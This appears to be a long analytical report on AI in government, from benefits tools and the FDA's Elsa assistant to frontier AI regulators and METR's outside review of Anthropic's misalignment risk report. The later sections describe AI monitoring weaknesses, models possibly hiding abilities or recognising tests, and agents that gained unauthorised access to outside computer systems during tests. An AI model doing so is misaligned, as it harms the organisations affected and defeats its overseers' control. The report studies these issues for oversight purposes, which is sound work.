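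The tool also saves less time than its drafting speed suggests. It drafts a ruling in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours for a person, but the referee then spends another 10–30 minutes checking the draft. This saves a lot of time on a three-hour case but none on a ten-minute case, which may even take longer. The pandemic backlog that prompted the project has since subsided.

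*Transforming Public Service* (2025), an awards entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, listed a reduction of up to 75% in decision time. But the agency was still testing the tool on old cases in March 2026, so claimants can't have been getting faster rulings from it then. The figure presumably refers to how quickly the tool produced drafts in tests.

A trial in Colorado shows why such figures need a comparison group. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool they had built to suggest questions for officials to ask when a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended. Officials worked on real past cases, some with the tool and some without it. Those with the tool rated it highly, and their questions were much better than those in the historical records. But officials without the tool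 did just as well and just as quickly. Something about the trial itself, perhaps the extra attention or the lack of interruptions, seems to have improved everyone's work. An agency that had compared the tool users' questions only with its old records would have credited the tool with the improvement.

The tool may still have made officials' work more consistent, which is valuable if a claimant's chances depend on who handles the case. The existing system also performs poorly in some programmes. Magesh and colleagues cite a 44% error rate among food-assistance denials, so a state does not necessarily protect anyone by refusing to try AI.

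Nevada could run a similar trial on live appeals. Referees would write a random share of rulings without AI, and senior referees would judge both kinds without knowing which ones used AI. The agency should also publish how often referees overrule the tool. If that rate keeps falling while senior referees find the same number of errors, the referees have stopped checking the tool's work.

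## Government agencies that adopt AI while overseeing it

Agencies that have to check the companies building AI may be unable to do so without using AI themselves, even though a cautious government might prefer to keep automation out of its offices after Robodebt. *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), an essay by Lizka Vaintrob for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this case for the US federal government.

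### The adoption gap

The argument starts from government's slower adoption of AI. Private employers' job adverts were four times as likely to involve AI as public ones, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were even further behind. Forethought expects the gap to widen because agencies will still have few technical staff, slow purchasing rules and old computer systems, and their officials will still get little reward for trying something new. Companies that use AI well, meanwhile, gain money and experience that help them use the next version.

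Even a constant delay can matter more as AI improves. Suppose AI's capability doubles every year, and agencies use tools two years older than the companies' tools. When the companies' tools score 4 on some scale, the agencies' tools score 1, a gap of 3. Two years later the scores are 16 and 4, a gap of 12. The agencies' tools are still a quarter as capable as the companies', though, so whether the agencies are worse off depends on the job.

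Forethought mainly worries that regulators that lack AI will be unable to test advanced models, audit companies without exposing their secrets, or supervise large numbers of AI agents. They would not understand what the companies were doing, and the companies would in effect regulate themselves. A government with little expertise of its own would also depend on its suppliers, who could use that dependence to escape oversight. And an agency that waits may have to adopt AI in a hurry after a crisis, when the systems are more dangerous and fewer companies sell them.

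The essay therefore recommends hiring technical staff, simplifying purchasing and organizing government data. It also calls for more testing capacity at agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and some separation between the officials who buy AI and those who regulate it. In case the government stays slow, it suggests building up outside evaluators and keeping teams of experts on standby.

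Forethought admits that hasty adoption could backfire. People who control the government's AI systems could use them to steer government decisions, and agencies could sacrifice reliability for speed where mistakes are catastrophic. Other countries might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. Adoption was meant to improve oversight of AI companies, but relying on their systems could weaken it.

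The essay's weakness is that it uses "adoption" for very different things. A regulator's staff don't learn how to test a model for dangerous abilities by using a chatbot to summarise emails, and the British office trials found no clear gain in a department's productivity even from summarising emails. The argument is much stronger for specialist staff and testing tools than for office assistants.

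### Objections to the adoption gap

One reader objected that governments lack the will to regulate AI, not the competence. He pointed to SB 1047, a California safety bill that he considered competently written but that the governor vetoed in 2024. Vaintrob replied that regulation needs both. Another reader added that distrust of the government's competence is a major argument against letting it regulate. The first reader answered that improving the whole government would be a very roundabout way to win that trust. Both sides have a point, but competence matters more once legislators are willing to act, and members of Congress have now put forward three serious proposals.

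The same reader objected that governments often act against people's interests, so making them more effective isn't always good. Vaintrob agreed, but thought almost no AI governance would be worse. This reply works for the agencies that test AI models, but less well for the police or the tax office, which Forethought's broad case for adoption also covers.

The most serious objection is that contracts enrich the companies the government should restrain, and that officials who depend on a product will hesitate to restrict it. Vaintrob thinks the extra revenue is small compared with what private customers spend, and that dependence is worst when an agency has one supplier and no experts. The Pentagon has at least shown that a customer can act against its supplier. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a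 "supply chain risk" although it reportedly used the company's Claude models in military operations. But the Pentagon and Anthropic had quarrelled partly over surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the episode is little evidence of whether an agency would restrict a useful product because it was unsafe.

### How a sensible rule becomes a checklist

Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, also wants the government to use AI, but expects many well-meant safeguards to go wrong. *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka, 2024) shows how this happened to the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA).

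The law offers about 300 security measures, called controls, and a team that builds government software is supposed to choose the ones that suit its project. But managers at several levels must sign off before the launch, and most of them can't judge which controls matter. Compliance officers have no reason to accept a shorter list, because if hackers later break in, everyone who signed off will have to explain why the team skipped some controls. One refusal stops the launch, so if five people must sign off and each would independently accept a short list 80% of the time, all five will accept it only 33% of the time.

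Teams therefore routinely implement all 300, which can add months or years. They have less time to test the software, so it ends up less secure than if they had applied the law as Congress wrote it. Pahlka calls this a "cascade of rigidity", in which a flexible rule becomes stricter at each level of the hierarchy.

She feared the same for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for public consultation, studies of fairness, and ways to appeal or opt out. The Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s. Read literally, the order might have required the Postal Service to let people opt out of having a machine read their envelopes. In one case an official told health researchers that they could not use "algorithms". That would have ruled out most data analysis, but someone corrected the mistake.

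President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but according to Brookings, his budget office kept many of its structures, including chief AI officers and public lists of how each agency uses AI. These lists allow a partial test of Pahlka's prediction.

### What federal agencies report

In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, five times as many as in 2023. Large agencies accounted for 76% of these uses. The Department of Justice mostly reported uses in law enforcement, and almost half of the uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs supported health care. These counts leave out the Department of Defense, and agencies compile them inconsistently. Some offices counted ordinary statistical software.

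Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", meaning AI is the principal basis for decisions with serious consequences. They are supposed to report how they tested these systems, how they monitor them, and how people can appeal decisions. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of this information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use.

That is hard to reconcile with a bureaucracy that follows every rule too strictly. Agencies evidently put systems into service without finishing the paperwork, though a blank entry doesn't prove that nobody tested the system. Pahlka's argument may hold for rules that let an official block a launch but not for reporting rules that nobody enforces. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status had not got beyond a pilot, perhaps because approvals are holding them up or because they are new.

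Brookings also lists obstacles that have little to do with safeguards. Agencies begin planning their budgets a year and a half ahead, so an AI tool may be obsolete by the time it is funded. From the start of 2025 they advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Contractors helped build 72% of the deployed systems whose developers are known, and as a result many agencies depend on outsiders to explain their own software.

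Pahlka (2024) proposed hiring people who understand the systems and removing rules that get in their way. Her Senate testimony, *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, described close to 10,000 pages of regulations on unemployment insurance in California, where one claims processor still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. She warned against having AI interpret such rules for officials, because the rules could then grow until no human could follow them. She said AI should instead suggest simplifications for Congress to pass.

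This is the choice between entrenching a dysfunction and exposing it, and Pahlka is right that exposing it is better. But somebody still has to know which rules are useless, because a necessary check can look like an unnecessary delay, as the officer whom Robodebt removed from the process must have.

### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medicines and many medical devices. It also oversees AI, which FDA (2026) describes as spreading across nearly every kind of product it regulates. In June 2025 the agency gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, originally based on Claude. At the launch, the FDA said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans, shorten scientific evaluations and choose which sites to inspect first. Elsa could also summarise reports of side effects and compare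 drug labels.

FDA commissioner Marty Makary said a reviewer had told him that a task that once took two to three days now took six minutes (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). This was one person's account of one unspecified task. By 2026, the law firm Fox Rothschild had extended the claim to whole submissions in an article titled *FDA’s AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*. The FDA's target for a standard review of a new drug is ten months, or roughly 210 working days, so saving three days would shorten the review by less than 1.5%, unless the task comes up many times.

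### What staff reported and how the agency answered

Staff had very different experiences, depending largely on what they asked Elsa to do. One reviewer told Al-Faruque about uploading test reports, comparing them with technical standards and finding only two minor mistakes. Officials who asked general questions got outdated answers, such as the name of the previous commissioner.

Others reported that Elsa invented sources. One reviewer told NOTUS that it had made up FDA guidance so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for it, according to *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*. The reviewer stopped using Elsa for drug-company letters that cite guidance. Three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). Another,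 quoted by Futurism, complained of wasting "a lot of extra time" on the vigilance it required. But Gizmodo's *FDA’s New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies* reports that three of the six current and former employees CNN interviewed had found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes.

Accounts from a handful of anonymous employees can't show how often Elsa was wrong, but they do show that some people took its wrong answers seriously. That is more worrying than errors everyone spots.

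The agency's answers were inconsistent. Makary told CNN he had not heard these concerns and that staff used Elsa voluntarily. A health department spokesperson told Engadget that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version of Elsa. Yet the department told NOTUS that anyone who knows language models knows they "inherently hallucinate", and that the FDA had therefore added safeguards and training.

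Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025) reports that the FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, first said Elsa "can't hallucinate" when working on documents because it has to cite them, then clarified that it could hallucinate outside the document libraries. Citations make errors easier to find, but a model can cite a real document and still summarise it wrongly. Walsh also pointed to the several layers of people who check the FDA's work. But Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School told BioSpace that people tend to trust AI and rarely catch all its errors (*FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*).

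The early complaints may not apply to today's Elsa. In March 2026 the FDA moved it from Claude to Google's Gemini, and in May it released version 4.0, which can search the web and run custom agents. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026) says the agency now also has an automated test that compares AI outputs with its own data. Publishing the results would help outsiders judge Elsa.

### Whether the FDA changed how it works

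The biggest change so far is to the agency's data. In 2025 Elsa could not access the FDA's files, so staff had to upload documents themselves. By May 2026 the FDA had merged more than 40 sources of applications and other submissions into one platform, HALO, and begun connecting it to Elsa. Officials said at the conference Turow attended that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information. If AI gathered it all instantly and checking its work took no time, reviewers could at most double their output.

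Scattered files were a dysfunction that reviewers surely knew about before Elsa, and AI seems to have given managers a stronger reason to fix it. But the old systems may also have protected confidentiality by accident. The FDA is not allowed to use one company's confidential application to judge a competitor's, and Turow points out that clumsy, separate databases helped keep them apart. The agency now needs access controls to do this. It says it has them, and that Elsa does not train on companies' data.

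The FDA has come closest to redesigning its work in inspections. In a pilot that began in April 2026, AI picks low-risk facilities for one-day inspections, which inspectors can extend if they find problems. Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months* reports that the agency had completed more than 40 assessments, and that most of the one-day inspections led to no action. This could mean either that the AI chose safe sites or that one day was too short to find the problems.

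The FDA plans to use the results to refine how it selects sites, which could make the problem worse. If short inspections miss faults, those sites will wrongly appear safe and keep getting short inspections. The agency could avoid this by fully inspecting a random share of the selected sites.

Drug reviews have changed less. The FDA said in December 2025 that more than 70% of its staff had used Elsa. It also offered them agents for multi-step tasks, including reviews, but use remained voluntary. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official, told PharmaVoice in July 2026 that she did not believe the agency used AI for final decisions. Clinical Research News' *Insider Views on the FDA’s Evolving Relationship with AI* (2026) reports that the agency has also announced trials that will send it results in real time, including one by Amgen in lung cancer. These trials could eventually change the order of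 a review by letting officials see data before an application is finished, but they are proofs of concept.

One good reason to leave the final decision to people is that reviewers are there to judge the quality of studies. Steven Musser, a senior FDA scientist, told the conference that AI may report that 100 papers describe a substance as dangerous and three as safe, without considering how good each study was.

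Nobody can yet say whether Elsa has made reviews faster or better, because so much else changed at the agency. By July 2026 Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all left, and Fakhouri found it unclear who was in charge of AI. According to BioPharma Dive, the main drug-review office was on its fifth director since January 2025. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that in November the agency was still recovering from the layoffs and early retirements of 2025, and that drug companies found the agency harder to deal with.

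If reviews slow down, the loss of staff may be the cause. If they don't, Elsa may be masking the shortage, which would let the government put off hiring experienced reviewers. This may even be the intention, since the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promised Congress to "do more with less". Reviewers who leave take with them years of knowledge about which studies to distrust, and Elsa can't yet replace that.

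### The public bodies that check frontier AI

The FDA has thousands of employees and can refuse to approve a drug. The public bodies that test the most advanced AI models are much smaller, and only the European one has comparable powers.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It tests models by agreement with their developers, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, but Congress has not given it the power to block a release. Brookings reports that a federal modernisation fund awarded the institute $10 million and the State Department $18.2 million to use generative AI in diplomacy. Congress later let the fund's authorisation lapse for two months.

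Britain's AI Security Institute began with £100 million in 2023 and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. It too relies on companies' cooperation. The European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical experts. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies, test their models, order them to withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were due to start in August 2026.

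Britain has many testers, but they must ask companies for access. The EU has strong powers but fewer people who can tell whether a company's technical answer is true. An overseer needs both powers and expertise, because a company can refuse a request that isn't binding, and it can give officials who lack expertise more documents than they can assess. Private evaluators such as METR have the expertise, but they also depend on what companies agree to show them.

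Some of the AI tools these bodies use matter more for oversight than others. The European Commission's GPT@EC, a chat assistant for its staff, may save time but doesn't test AI models. Inspect, the free testing software that the British institute released in 2024, can test a model on many tasks and have another model mark the answers. People could never mark so many by hand, which supports Forethought's claim that overseers need AI. But the marking model often comes from one of the companies under scrutiny, and it may miss the same things as the model it marks, so human experts should regularly mark a random sample themselves.

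### What three American bills would add

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward as of early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they would make different demands on the regulator's staff.

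| Proposal | What sets it apart | What the regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Experts who can justify each decision without a fixed standard |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Enough testers to keep up with releases |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Experts willing to work there without becoming too close to the company |

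The MONITOR Act would give the regulator the most predictable workload but also the most obvious bottleneck. If companies submit models faster than the staff can test them, the easiest way to shorten the queue is to test less, and approval could become a formality.

The government would probably learn most from the SAFE AI Act, because evaluators inside a company can see how it trains and uses its models before release, and could notice problems that don't show in the finished model. But most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, and by then the companies will have released several new generations of models.

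Some of that delay may be unavoidable. Pahlka told the Senate that hiring a technologist into government can easily take nine months or longer. Whichever proposal it chooses, Congress could shorten the delay by letting the new regulator hire quickly and pay well from the day the law passes. It should also let technical experts assess the applicants. A young man who had beaten 600 other security researchers in a Pentagon contest applied for a job there, and the personnel office rejected him and advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years first.

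## An outside review of an AI company's safeguards

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has already let in a private evaluator, METR, which reviews the company's own assessments of how dangerous its models are. One review, from October 2026, shows what an outsider can find and what happens afterwards. The institution here is Anthropic's process for judging whether its models are safe enough to train and use, and its final output is sound decisions about this. AI is part of that process. Automated monitors check records of what the company's agents have done, and Claude reviewed the company's risk assessment.

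### The company's argument

An AI model is *misaligned* if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe, either inside the company or through customers' use. It covered the models that existed on 15 July, including an unreleased one that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall than its Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February, though it thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating.

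The argument consists of eight claims. Six of them answer questions about the models and the safeguards:

| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Do the models have strong abilities that they hide? | Unlikely |
| How much harm should we expect from misalignment that Anthropic knows about? | Little |
| Could a model be severely misaligned in general without anyone knowing? | Very unlikely |
| How much harm should we expect from severe misalignment that appears only in some situations? | Little |
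| Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in some situations? | Likely |
| Would they prevent one from unknown, general misalignment? | Somewhat likely |

The other two claims are that Anthropic has thought of the right threats and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building misalignment into a model.

The "very unlikely" in the third row depends on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an examination of how Anthropic trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic claimed only that two of these make hidden misalignment "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Anthropic admitted one possible shared weakness: models may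 recognise tests more often than it believes.

### What METR could see

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether the company's conclusions followed from the evidence it presented, but had no independent way to check whether that evidence was complete.

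Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes, mostly to wording, after hearing the company's comments, and kept all its conclusions.

### Low risk because the models could not do enough

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so the conclusion may not hold for more capable models.

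Multiplying three probabilities gives a rough estimate of the risk of catastrophe: that a model is seriously misaligned, that a misaligned model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and that the safeguards then fail. Suppose these are 10%, 1% and 50%. The risk is 0.05%, or one in 2,000, and it is that low almost entirely because of the 1%. If a more capable model raises the 1% to 20%, the risk rises to 1%, twenty times as high, although the model is no more misaligned and the safeguards are no worse. These numbers are invented, but any assessment that relies on limited capabilities has the same problem, since Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable.

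The safeguards may also become less effective. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. A reviewer can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it if they already thought the conclusion likely. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the company's method gives a result of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A "low" result would lower the reviewer's estimate only to about 17%. If the method missed a high risk 10% of the time instead, the same result would lower the estimate to under 3%.

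METR's agreement with the low rating is mostly evidence about what the models of July 2026 could do. It adds little support for Anthropic's methods, and the review's findings about those methods are more important than its agreement with the rating.

### Monitoring was weaker than the public could see

Anthropic has two main kinds of safeguard for its internal use of AI. Some block an action before it happens, such as confining an agent to an isolated environment or having someone review its code. Others check records afterwards for signs of trouble. Checking afterwards works reasonably well for harm that people can undo but helps little with harm they can't, so Anthropic's report treats the two separately.

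The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because describing a gap in a monitoring system could help someone exploit it. But without the examples, outsiders can't tell whether the company has closed the gap. METR can usefully warn them that it exists, though a general warning puts much less pressure on a company than a specific fault that journalists and customers can keep asking about.

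Anthropic's staff had written the examples down, so the company presumably knew about them before METR did. The public therefore learned more from the review than the people with the authority to repair the monitoring did. In that respect the review resembles the Dutch and Australian inquiries more than the café office's log, except that METR published its findings before any catastrophe.

Anthropic disclosed some embarrassing mistakes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, discusses several. In one case, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, the company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Few companies publish such mistakes, and Anthropic deserves some credit for doing so. But the mistakes support METR's doubts. The safeguards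 have to work at a company where agents produce far more than people can read. Code review is one of the safeguards Anthropic lists, and it has become less thorough at another software company that uses a lot of AI.

### How Anthropic responded

The clearest response is that Anthropic let the criticism appear unredacted. That is to its credit, although vetoing it would have looked terrible.

In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a long reply to a different critic, Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints it. Amodei accepted that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes, but listed decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer, such as strong filters against biological weapons. The reply defends Anthropic's record and motives, but it doesn't answer METR, because a company with excellent motives can still have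 a poor monitoring system.

Calvin complained that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, a reviewer can find the assurance inadequate, as METR did, without obliging the company to do anything.

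Reviews can still change what a company writes. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR originally found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, then published an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. Such changes are useful because a clearer argument is easier to check next time. But improving the argument for a model's safety doesn't make the model safer, and a company that improves only the argument has found a workaround.

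### An incident that turned up in the paperwork

The best evidence that outsiders can expose a fault comes from a less formal part of the process. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The company that built the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic found the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did.

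Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material to share with METR, and the transcripts included a fourth incident, from January. Preparing records for an outside reviewer was enough to expose the gap in the company's search, before METR had examined anything.

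Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 years of full-time work.

The scan found all four known incidents again, which is only partly reassuring. A scan that catches half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so this one probably catches more than half. But a scan that catches 80% would find all four about 41% of the time, so this one could easily still miss one incident in five. The four also happened in tests built by the same partner, which may have made them unusually easy to recognise. And, as in code review, a Claude model may overlook the same problems as the Claude models it checks. Anthropic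 could measure the scan's detection rate by planting some realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the scan finds.

All four questions have fairly good answers here. People with authority learned of the gap and changed the search, and the wider search removed at least the fault that had caused the omission. AI made the search possible, but the prospect of an outside reader exposed the gap.

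### More access and more redactions

METR's access has improved since the misalignment review. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had begun to receive company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. According to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

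METR published the first results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An early warning is only useful if people act on it, and here the company and its reviewer could disagree about whether the same models had triggered it.

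The public saw less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. The redactions are understandable, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. But closer access doesn't automatically help the public, because people outside METR have to take its word for more as it learns more from confidential material.

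That makes METR's independence important, and Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too little of it. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

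He is plainly right about the power, since Anthropic volunteered for this arrangement and could end it. The evidence on independence is more mixed, because METR published a harsh verdict when Anthropic could have vetoed it. People who understand these systems well enough to evaluate them have also often worked at the companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he would join METR, arguing that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. A strict rule against past ties would exclude him, and METR would lose someone who knows where to look. Barring former employees from leading reviews of their old employer for a few years seems a reasonable compromise.

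Even an independent evaluator would have trouble knowing what to check. An auditor compares a company's accounts with detailed standards that the whole profession uses. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI safety has no equivalent. Companies don't make standardised claims that can be cleanly verified, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. METR's reviews are therefore expert opinions on an argument, and other experts need to see the evidence before they can disagree usefully. Congress could remove Gyges's objection about power by making access compulsory, but it can't create a method of measurement by law. Public overseers, already short of technical staff, would face the same problem.

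### The training delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, about six weeks after the misalignment review, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Amodei also said that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

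*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The security improvements were to protect its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a model. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

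Anthropic might well have made the same decisions without the review, although METR had criticised its case on alignment a few weeks earlier. Amodei had already called for slower development in September, and Cotra noted that month that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI had announced a slowdown in August, after an agent it was testing in July hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The review may have helped people inside Anthropic who wanted a delay, but only Anthropic could confirm that.

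The two decisions also have quite different effects on the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, if kept up throughout a period of very rapid progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
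| 60–90-day wait, on the same assumption | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

Amodei suggests the 60–90-day wait as a starting point for legislation. The estimates come from a model of how AI progress might unfold and are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the figure for pretraining is slightly too low. The large difference still makes sense. Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits, so the run can start in January with better methods and make up most of the lost time. A 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 5–7% of its length. The 14-day wait is shorter, but it applies to every new model and interrupts the process by which one model helps build the next.

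Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it longer. He would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Counting days is a fair way to judge the measures as a slowdown, but the delay was also meant to give Anthropic time to fix its safeguards. If it uses the six weeks to repair its monitoring and secure its weights, the delay could be well worth it even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. If it starts training in January with the same weaknesses, the delay will have achieved very little. METR's embedded staff are in a good position to check. Anthropic should let them publish a list of the faults they knew about in October and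 say how many it had repaired before training began, without describing the unrepaired ones.

### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

A company has the authority to repair its own monitoring, but when AI finds faults in other people's software, whoever finds them usually has to wait for somebody else to fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% had a recorded fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

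The maintainers are the people responsible for a piece of software. For commercial software they are usually employees, but many widely used open-source programs depend on a few volunteers. A maintainer who receives a report of a flaw has to confirm that it is real, decide how urgent it is, write a repair, and test that the repair doesn't break anything for users. They then release a new version, which protects users only once they install it. AI has made finding flaws very fast, but most of the later steps still need someone who knows the program and has time.

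The 4% figure probably makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Some reports will be recent, some may turn out to be duplicates or harmless, and a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. But the backlog would still be large after any plausible correction. If maintainers fixed 100 flaws a month, they would need about four years to fix all 4,866, even if Anthropic stopped looking for more.

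Finding the flaws may still be worthwhile, because attackers can search with AI too, and a maintainer who knows about a dangerous flaw can at least deal with it first. It becomes counterproductive when there are so many reports that maintainers miss the dangerous ones. Anthropic could help by sending the most serious flaws first, with a tested repair attached. The maintainer would still have to review the repair, so the company should also pay for some of the time this takes.
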